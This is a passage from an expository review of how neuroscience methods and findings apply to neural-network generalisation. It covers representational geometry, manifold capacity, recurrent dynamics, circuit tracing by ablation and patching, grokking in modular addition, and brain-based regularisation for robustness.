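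The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex. Just before each image appeared, CCGP for the context was above chance in all three areas. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP there was at chance, meaning that a simple readout of the context did not generalise to new conditions.

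Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read almost all of these groupings from the monkeys' code, although an abstract code can be so limited that a linear decoder reads only a few variables from it. Bernardi and colleagues explain that moderately distorting a parallel arrangement lets a linear decoder read the extra groupings with little loss of generalisation.

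When the monkeys made errors, CCGP for the context was lower by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. The accuracy of ordinary decoding also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, but its measurements were much noisier and the drop was not significant. This difference in significance is weak evidence that the geometry in particular matters for behaviour, because the two drops were about the same size in the prefrontal areas. A lapse of attention could also have caused both the errors and the change in geometry.

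Researchers have since looked for the same geometry in people. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports single-neuron recordings from the hippocampus and several other brain areas. The team concludes in *The shape of our thoughts* that the hippocampus helps people acquire and use abstract knowledge quickly.

Training can produce this geometry in an artificial network. Bernardi's group trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, only these two had CCGP above chance in the last hidden layer, although a linear decoder could read all 35 with high accuracy. The experiment changed the task and observed the geometry, so it did not test whether changing the geometry would make the network generalise better. High CCGP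 guarantees that a suitable linear readout would generalise to the tested conditions, but not that the brain or the network uses one.

### How many categories a readout can separate

CCGP concerns one distinction at a time, but recognising objects requires many. The set of activity patterns an object produces when seen from every angle and distance is called its manifold. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) point out in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* that even neurons in IT remain sensitive to changes in angle and distance, so the manifolds don't shrink to single points, and the brain's later stages must still separate them.

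Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear readout can separate manifolds. If P manifolds in the activity of N neurons are each assigned at random to one of two groups, the capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a linear readout can still separate the groups with high probability. If every manifold were a point, the capacity would be 2, so a readout from 1,000 neurons could separate 2,000 objects. If every manifold stretched without limit along D dimensions, the capacity would be 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 10, that is 2/21, and the same 1,000 neurons would be enough for only about 95 objects. Real manifolds have capacities between these extremes.

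Chung and colleagues showed that a manifold's radius R and dimension D largely determine the capacity. They calculate both from the points on the manifold that matter most for placing the boundary. According to *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), the capacity stays the same if R√D does, so a manifold with a radius of 0.5 and 16 dimensions is as hard to separate as one with a radius of 1 and four dimensions. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that manifolds are also harder to separate when their centres lie in similar directions or when they vary along parallel directions.

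Compact manifolds make the trained categories easier to separate, so one might expect them to help with new categories as well. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found the opposite for dimension. They start from the number of neurons needed to separate P manifolds,

N_crit = P·D / [Ψ(1 + R⁻²)],

where Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its manifolds more than it needs to. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the readout needs about 11 neurons. Halving D cuts this to between five and six.

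The researchers trained several kinds of network on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, varying the training settings. All the networks reached at least 88% test accuracy. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features to recognise the different categories of CIFAR-100. Networks whose manifolds for the CIFAR-10 categories had low dimension and low utility did worse on the new categories, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was a poor predictor of this performance. Chou and colleagues think that such networks have specialised too much, discarding variation that was unnecessary for the old categories but is needed for new ones.

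They next tried to predict how well publicly available networks would perform on new datasets. Each of 20 architectures had two sets of trained weights, and the newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 architectures, dimension and utility favoured the same set. Across nine new datasets, that set did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Across all 20 architectures, the set with higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37% of comparisons.

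The margin is less impressive than it looks, and the controlled experiments are better evidence. The markers favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 cases, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. The markers also did badly on the two largest vision transformers, where five of 18 forecasts were correct.

In those experiments, the markers did not predict how well a network would cope with noise, blur or other corruption of familiar categories. Ordinary test accuracy predicted this best. High dimension alone doesn't indicate a good network, since untrained networks have it too. All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether keeping the dimension high improves transfer or merely accompanies it, Chou's group suggests adding a penalty on geometry to training.

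### Dynamics in recurrent networks

The measurements so far treat each input as producing one fixed pattern of activity. In a recurrent network, units also receive the network's own previous activity, so the pattern changes over time and can store a memory. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of change that carries out one step of a computation. In a ring attractor, for example, activity settles at one point on a ring and stays there, so the network can remember an angle.

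Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on many tasks and found that tasks that required remembering an angle shared a ring attractor. When units could have only positive activity, clusters of units implemented such motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. The networks could also reuse motifs to learn a related task quickly. Reuse is a plausible route to generalisation, but removing a cluster tests only whether the trained tasks depend on it.

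In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) asked which connections a network needs when conditions change. They trained agents to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials, no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its location by adding up its speed over time. Mice can learn the same task, and they need the medial entorhinal cortex to do so.

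The researchers split the matrix of recurrent weights into a sum of simple parts, called modes:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode responds to one pattern of activity, vᵢ, and drives another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The two strongest modes tracked the agent's location. With only the five strongest modes, the agent still collected over 75% of rewards at the speeds used in training. It needed at least 224 modes to collect over 99%, and more than 128 to locate the reward accurately at unfamiliar speeds without a cue.

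The weak modes correct errors. When Hawes and Nolan suddenly changed the agent's speed, its internal estimate of location was wrong for one step. The full network corrected the estimate on the next step, but a network cut down to its two strongest modes did not. Cutting the connections from the weak modes to either of the two strongest quickly reduced the rewards on uncued trials to zero.

These experiments change the connections directly, so they are better evidence than a correlation. They also support Lampinen's warning about features that explain little variance. One component of the activity accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. Still, removing weak modes from a trained network shows only that this network relied on them. A network trained with few modes from the start might have learned another way to correct its errors.

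Rajpal and Goodman (2026) argue in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* that low-dimensional representations help networks generalise. Their network had to predict the next value of a ten-number signal generated by three hidden variables. A fixed recurrent network fed into a trained bottleneck layer, and a linear readout made the prediction. The network could predict signals from systems it had never seen, but when the bottleneck was removed, it fitted the training data and failed on new systems.

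Removing the bottleneck also removed the only layer that learned an internal representation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low dimension. The best bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input, although its activity varied mainly along three dimensions. Rajpal and Goodman also measured how much better the bottleneck's overall state predicts its own future than individual units do. This quantity fell and then rose during training, and higher final values accompanied better generalisation. It followed a similar course in rats learning a maze, but nobody manipulated it in either case.

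### Generalising to longer inputs

Networks often fail when test strings are longer than any in their training data, whereas a child who has learned to add short numbers can also add long ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) traces this to the information a network uses to determine its next step.

One way a learner could reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position and look up the positions in reverse order. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it would have no experience with position 41. Another learner could move a counter up by one for each symbol it receives and down by one for each symbol it outputs. At each output step, it retrieves whatever it stored when the counter last had the same value. It uses only whether two counter values match, not the values themselves. A match means the same thing at any length, so this learner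 has met every kind of situation by the time it has reversed strings of two symbols.

He and Wu build the counter from rings that advance together. A ring with three states and a ring with four return to the same joint state only after 12 steps. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states use 28 units in total and take 2,310 steps to repeat. In their account, the rings correspond to grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, whose activity repeats at regular intervals as an animal moves. The units that detect matches correspond to place cells in the hippocampus, which fire at particular locations.

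The researchers supplied this spatial memory ready-made and trained only a controller that moves the counters, on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols. Of the 30 runs with spatial memory that learned these short strings, 27 also succeeded on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. Among the other networks' runs that learned the short strings, 12 of 19 with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, succeeded on the longer ones, as did none of the 19 with small transformers. Five tasks, including reversal and binary addition, were solved only by the networks with spatial memory.

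Replacing the rings after training changed the length a network could handle, without any retraining. For a clock that repeats after L steps, the theory predicts that accuracy at reversing a longer random string of n binary symbols will be

[L + ½(n − L)]/n.

With L = 60 and n = 120, that is 75%. The measured accuracies differed from the predicted curve by an average of 0.27 percentage points. With rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 states, networks trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

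The researchers also blurred the matching, so that the memory returned a mixture of records from nearby counter values. Every network still learned the short strings. On strings of length 500, accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that needed memory, but was unaffected on a task that needed no counter. This is the most precise of these interventions because it changes one property and damages generalisation only where the theory predicts.

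A network with the right memory can still learn the wrong rule. Controllers trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols learned a rule that worked on those sums but failed on longer ones. Training on sums of up to 20 symbols almost eliminated the problem. Other designs can also work. He and Wu cite transformers that copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols. The transformers' position codes rotate with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 5,005.

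All the tasks use strings of discrete symbols, so the results don't show that the same memory would help with noisy images or adversarial attacks. The argument that brains work this way relies on a reinterpretation of earlier recordings, but the claim can be tested. According to He and Wu, the hippocampus replays past experience by running the grid cells through their stored states. They say that a replay during which the grid cells' activity did not change would refute this.

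## Tracing circuits and testing them by intervention

Hawes and Nolan cut a network's weak connections and showed that the network depended on them. Working out what a set of connections computes is harder. Neuroscientists and AI researchers do this in much the same way, by looking for a circuit, a group of units whose connections carry out one step of the processing, such as the dot detector in Cowley's compact model of V4. Mineault and colleagues hope that neuroscientists will also be able to use techniques developed for tracing circuits in AI systems.

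### From tuning curves to patching

| Step | In an artificial network | In a brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find what a unit responds to | Run a million images through the network | Show an animal a few thousand images |
| Map its tuning curve | Vary one property of the input and plot the activity | Do the same, averaging over repeated showings |
| Follow the connections | Read the weights | Trace synapses with an electron microscope |
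| Propose an algorithm | Write down what the weights should compute | Write a model of the circuit |
| Ablate a part | Set its activity to zero | Silence neurons with a lesion, a drug or light |
| Patch in other activity | Copy the activity from another input | Stimulate neurons, usually crudely |
| Rebuild the circuit | Set the weights by hand | No practical equivalent |

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. For a V1 neuron, the property might be the angle of an edge, and the curve might peak at 30° and fall to almost nothing by 60°. The curve only suggests what the neuron is for. The rest of the brain may not use the neuron's response, so researchers test whether it does by intervening on the neuron.

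Ablation can miss units that matter. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the network needs at least one of them. The result also depends on what replaces the missing activity, such as zero or the unit's average.

Patching asks a more specific question. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run both prompts, then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one unit's activity copied from the Eiffel Tower run. Let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

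(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum).

If D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and −2 after the patch, the effect is 0.25, so copying this unit's activity moves D a quarter of the way from its Colosseum value to its Eiffel Tower value.

Tracing circuits and testing them by intervention is much easier in an artificial network, where every weight and activation is visible, the same input gives the same activity every time, and an ablation can be undone. Much of neuroscience's statistical methodology doesn't carry over, because it exists to handle noise, which most trained networks don't have. Circuit tracing works best when activity passes through the layers once, but the cortex is full of loops, so silencing a neuron also changes that neuron's own inputs a few milliseconds later. This makes it unclear which effects are direct.

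### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) studying networks this way, one circuit at a time, and making claims specific enough to test. Their most complete example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Cammarata and colleagues later described these detectors in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021).

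The researchers began with the images that excited each unit most, which contained curves at a particular angle. They then rotated images and plotted the responses. As the curve turned away from one unit's preferred angle, that unit's activity fell and its neighbour's rose, so the units together covered the full circle. Drawings of plain curves gave similar results, so the units were probably not responding to something else that often appears with curves in photographs.

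The weights show how the detection works. Each curve detector receives input from units in earlier layers that respond to short lines and rougher curves. At each point along the preferred curve, the weights are positive for lines that run along the curve and negative for lines that cut across it. This pattern is nearly the same in every detector, apart from rotation.

The researchers then used this rule to set the weights of a small set of curve detectors by hand. The artificial detectors responded much like the originals. Putting them into InceptionV1 in place of the learned ones restored part of the accuracy that the network lost without any curve detectors. Rebuilding is a harder test than ablation, since a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would not produce a working part. The restoration was only partial, so the learned units do something the rule leaves out. The test used ordinary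 photographs, so it doesn't show which version is more robust to adversarial ones.

### How a network that adds numbers stops memorising

A second circuit is directly relevant to generalisation because researchers could watch it replace a worse solution. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. Its accuracy on those rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

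The network that generalises turns each number into an angle. With w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. Its middle layers then combine these using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score, a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies w. Each cosine reaches 1 when c is the right answer. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because 113 always corresponds to a whole number of turns. For example, 50 + 80 = 130 has the same angle as 17, the correct answer.

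One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin between the right answer and some wrong ones would be tiny. The network Nanda's group studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a whole turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

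Nanda and colleagues found most of this in the weights. The matrix that maps the 512 hidden units to the answer scores consists of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, plus a residual under 0.55% of the matrix's size. For 433 of the hidden units, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

The ablations confirmed this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, though the loss was already so small that this made no practical difference to accuracy. Removing the ten patterns from the hidden activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

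Once the researchers knew the final circuit, they could re-examine the training. They measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies, though its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers that had been overriding the new circuit.

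For thousands of passes, researchers could not tell from the training or test score that the mechanism was changing. The shape and colour rules posed the same problem, but here researchers could see both solutions inside one network. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to weight decay, which favours the generalising circuit once it exists because that circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

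That explanation fits Nanda's networks, which did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but it can't cover every case. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews work in which networks grokked under plain gradient descent, with no penalty on weights. Leon also tested seven brain-inspired additions on two other small tasks, and the most helpful was homeostasis, which regulates how active each unit is.

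Other networks may not add in the same way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical operations with similar structure. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce different circuits for modular addition, and that some networks used far more frequencies than transformers do.

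The unseen pairs also came from the same table of sums as the training pairs, so the network generalised without any distribution shift. The method took a lot of manual work on a task whose mathematics is unusually tidy. The two measures require the final frequencies, so nobody could have used them to predict when the jump would come.

### Dependence on single units

A sign of good generalisation would be more practical if it didn't require understanding the algorithm. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) looked for such a sign by ablating more and more units in random order and plotting how quickly accuracy fell. They reasoned that a network that memorises each example uses more of its capacity than one that has found a pattern, so losing a random unit is more likely to reduce its accuracy.

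The researchers first forced some networks to memorise by shuffling the training labels. Under ablation, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. The researchers then trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 photographs with their true labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

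The area under the ablation curve was useful for choosing training settings. Across 96 settings, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. When the researchers used it to choose among 48 settings, they picked one of the best five 83% of the time.

Networks that generalise well tend to depend less on single units, but training a network to tolerate missing units doesn't guarantee that it will generalise well. Dropout trains this tolerance by silencing a random fraction of units at each training step. In Morcos's experiments, dropout protected networks up to the fraction silenced in training, but beyond that, networks that had memorised shuffled labels still lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. A network can apparently keep just enough copies of each memorised answer to withstand the level of dropout used in training.

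The same paper questioned a habit that AI researchers share with neuroscientists, which is to concentrate on units with a clear preference. The researchers measured each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activity for its favourite category and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. Such units turned out to be no more important than others. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by ablation was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers, and in a network for handwritten digits it was 0.10.

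Later work qualified and strengthened this. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, cites a study in which units selective for the angle of an edge did matter more than others. It also points out that ablation can show only whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that discouraged or encouraged class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse.

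All of these results concern test images from the same distribution as the training images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with lower selectivity were more robust to naturalistic corruptions such as noise and blur, but less robust to adversarial attacks. Tuning selectivity to improve one kind of robustness could therefore reduce the other.

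### Borrowing a localiser from brain imaging

The position of the brain's language areas varies from person to person, so neuroscientists who study language with fMRI have to find them in each person separately. They use a short test called a functional localiser, in which the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The researchers then select the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences.

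AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same test to 18 language models and selected the units with the largest difference. Ablating these units, at most about 1% of the total, severely damaged performance on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language areas better than random units did.

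This seems to contradict Morcos, since selectivity was a good guide to importance here. But AlKhamissi's group removed the most selective units together, so redundant units among them couldn't compensate for the loss. The group also measured selectivity for language as a whole rather than for one category among many. However, removing random units is a fairly lenient comparison. Units chosen for a large response to sentences may just be unusually active, and removing very active units could damage a model whatever their function. A comparison with equally active units that don't prefer sentences would be more convincing.

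The researchers also tried localisers for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts. They found specialised units in some models, but the results varied a lot between models. The method is attractive for studying robustness because it is fast, needing only two sets of inputs. It isn't restricted to language, so researchers could compare inputs that a network handles well with altered versions that it gets wrong. But a localiser only identifies which units respond differently, and researchers would still have to trace what those units do.

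### Models built from wiring diagrams

The closest equivalent in a brain to a neural network's weights is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in those unknowns by training a network constrained by the connectome.

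Their model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, arranged like the repeating columns of a fly's visual system. The strength of each connection is

(sign) × (number of synapses) × (strength per synapse for that pair of cell types).

The researchers fixed the synapse numbers and signs using biological data. Neurons of the same type share their remaining parameters, so the model had only 734 parameters to learn for about 1.5 million connections. The researchers trained it to estimate motion in natural videos, which a fly's visual system plausibly has to do, without using any recordings of neurons.

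The trained models nevertheless reproduced findings from 26 earlier studies of real flies. They predicted which cells respond to increases in light and which to decreases, and that the cell types T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion. This is a stronger result than a good score from a digital twin, which is trained on the responses it predicts. It also suggests that researchers can identify a mechanism from the wiring and a sensible guess at the task, at least in a circuit where the same columns repeat hundreds of times.

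Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the whole fly brain with simple spiking neurons, without training the model. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding. Crude guesses at missing parameters are therefore sometimes enough, although the other fly model had to learn them.

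In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) show that a recurrent circuit's wiring is not enough to determine how it works. They gave a "student" network exactly the same connections as a "teacher" but left the properties of its individual neurons unknown, then trained it to reproduce the teacher's output. The student often succeeded with quite different internal activity. Training it to also match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed most of this difference. Proposals to map the brain's reward circuits would therefore also need some recordings from the same circuits, though a small subset of neurons might be enough.

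### What happened when neuroscientists studied a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017) asked how to tell whether any of these methods leads to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as the chip's "behaviours".

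They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to be essential only to that game, so it would be misleading to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors, as a neuroscientist might have done. Some transistors had neat tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they have no direct role in producing it. The researchers also analysed the wiring, the average activity of whole regions and the main dimensions of the activity. These analyses found real features, including the chip's clock signal, but none showed how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

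Even if removing a part abolishes a behaviour, the part may not be for that behaviour. Researchers can easily infer that it is when they find units with a localiser and then ablate them. This problem remains even though the chip in Jonas and Kording's experiment is an odd substitute for a brain. Engineers designed the chip with almost no redundancy, whereas brains learn, adapt and usually survive the loss of a neuron. Jonas and Kording also used three complicated programs as their behaviours, and a good experimenter would have chosen simpler ones.

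The study also shows that seeing a system's wiring is not enough to understand it, since Jonas and Kording had the complete circuit and every transistor's activity. Nanda's group did better partly because its task was simple and partly because it had a precise algorithm to test. The group could ablate whatever the algorithm did not need and predict that performance would not suffer.

### Circuit tracing in 2026

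Researchers who trace circuits in large models have long worried that neurons are the wrong parts to study, because many neurons seemed polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied its units instead.

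In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) rejects much of the evidence for superposition, including the example he helped to publish in *Zoom In*. In that example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons, but he reports that no later neuron reads the signal back out. He also found that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable, but that 99% to 100% were in a version of the same size, trained on the same data, with modern architectural improvements. Counting positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

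He acknowledges that this figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity one ignores. His colleagues ran firmer tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model for each word fragment it processed, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

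*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs even though its output is consistent. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

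inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number it needed for each word fragment rose about twentyfold. Larger models may have cleaner parts, but fully explaining any one answer would involve many more of them.

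Every transistor in the chip is easy to interpret, since it is just a switch, but that didn't help Jonas and Kording understand the whole chip. If Cammarata is right, he has removed one serious obstacle to tracing circuits in large models, but as with the chip, someone still has to work out how thousands of interpretable neurons combine.

Two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable benefits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text has gone well enough for Anthropic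 to build monitors on it, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These monitors can help catch a model misbehaving on a particular input. But explaining why a network will keep working on inputs nobody has tried requires the kind of account that Nanda's group gave for modular addition, and no one has produced one for a large model.

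## Transferring a property of the brain to a network

Nobody has yet traced the circuits that make a brain robust, but researchers can try to transfer its robustness to a network without fully understanding it. One way is neural regularisation, which adds a term to the network's training that rewards representations resembling recorded brain activity. Researchers don't specify which features of the recordings are useful, and rely on the network learning them during training. The other way is to build in a known property of biological vision, such as the filters in V1 or the poor eyesight of infants. Researchers then have to guess which property matters, but they often need no new recordings.

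### The extra term in the loss

In neural regularisation, a network learns by reducing

total loss = task loss + λ × dissimilarity to recorded activity.

The task loss measures the network's mistakes on labelled pictures. The dissimilarity measures how much the network's internal activity differs from the brain's when both receive the same pictures. Both terms affect the same early layers, so the features that the network uses to classify pictures also have to resemble the brain's. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ makes the network match the brain's activity at the expense of classifying pictures correctly.

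An early example comes from Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how similar the activity was in a mouse's visual cortex (S_brain) and in the network (S_net), on a scale from −1 to 1. The penalty for the pair was

[artanh(S_net) − artanh(S_brain)]².

Artanh stretches both ends of the scale, so errors about very similar or very dissimilar pictures are penalised more. If S_brain is 0.8 and S_net is 0.2, the penalty is 0.80. If they are 0.3 and −0.3, the gap is still 0.6 but the penalty is only 0.38.

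### Which brain, which layer and which comparison

Li's group matched the network's similarities between pictures to the brain's, as in RSA. Safarani, Nix and colleagues instead attached a readout to one layer and trained the network to predict each neuron's response, as a digital twin does (*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, 2021). Li and colleagues consider their method the tighter constraint, because a readout can compensate for large differences between the network's representation and the brain's.

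Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, object to matching similarities because electrodes typically record about a hundred neurons, which respond to only part of the picture, yet the method forces a whole layer of the network to resemble them. Unreliable neurons can also mask the responses of the others, although Li's group had already reduced this problem by giving noisy neurons less weight. Pirlot's group uses deep canonical correlation analysis, which passes the brain's responses and the network's responses through two small additional networks and trains these to make their outputs correlate. This can detect complicated relationships, but it may also weaken the constraint, since the additional networks could produce much of the match by themselves.

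The choice of species is a compromise because mice allow very large recordings but have a less sophisticated visual system than primates. The choice of brain area also matters. According to *Monkey upload*, V1 may be a poor source of robustness because the slightest change to an image alters the activity of its edge detectors. The project therefore aligned several stages of a network with several areas of the macaque visual system. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from IT.

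Two other studies used human data. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI to compare seven visual areas. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. EEG is inexpensive and records timing precisely, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

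| | Recordings | Layer that must match | Comparison | Robustness test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 neurons at a time, mouse V1 | One of five, selected during training | Similarities between pictures | Random noise, adversarial attacks |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 neurons, V1 of two macaques | An early layer that predicts V1 well | Readout | 14 kinds of image corruption |
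| Pirlot and colleagues | About 100 neurons at a time, V1 of three macaques | The first of four stages | Deep canonical correlation | A one-step adversarial attack |
| Dapello and colleagues | Neurons in macaque IT | A late stage | CKA | Adversarial attacks |
| Shao and colleagues | fMRI of seven areas, mainly one person | The last layer before the labels | Readout | Adversarial attacks |
| Guo and colleagues | EEG of ten people | Various combinations of four blocks | Readouts of several designs | Adversarial attacks |

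Li's group let training determine which layer corresponds to V1. They computed the network's similarity as a weighted average over five layers, and training adjusted these averaging weights along with the rest of the network. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on one layer, most often the fifth of about eighteen. Once one layer resembles the brain, the penalty is small and the other layers can remain unchanged. Neural regularisation may therefore change only a small part of a network.

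### Why most of these experiments need a digital twin

Neural recordings are too noisy to use directly as a training target. Li's group showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. They repeated only 100 of these, ten times each, to cover as many pictures as possible. For the repeated photographs, the correlation between a similarity calculated from single showings and the average over all the repeats was 0.39.

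They then trained a small digital twin on the recordings, with extra inputs for pupil position, pupil size and running speed. Similarities from the twin's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averages. The group used these predictions, averaged over eight recording sessions, as the training target. A network trained with the raw recordings instead did not gain the same robustness.

Safarani's group needed a twin because the monkeys had viewed about 24,000 photographs, but the network had to learn to classify 100,000 others. The twin predicted the monkeys' neural responses to all of these. Training with the real responses alone raised robustness to 109% of that of a network trained only on labels, and training with the predicted responses raised it to 118%.

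The network imitates another artificial network, the twin, so it picks up effects of the twin's architecture along with information from the brain. This makes it harder to tell which of the two produced a gain.

### Results from V1

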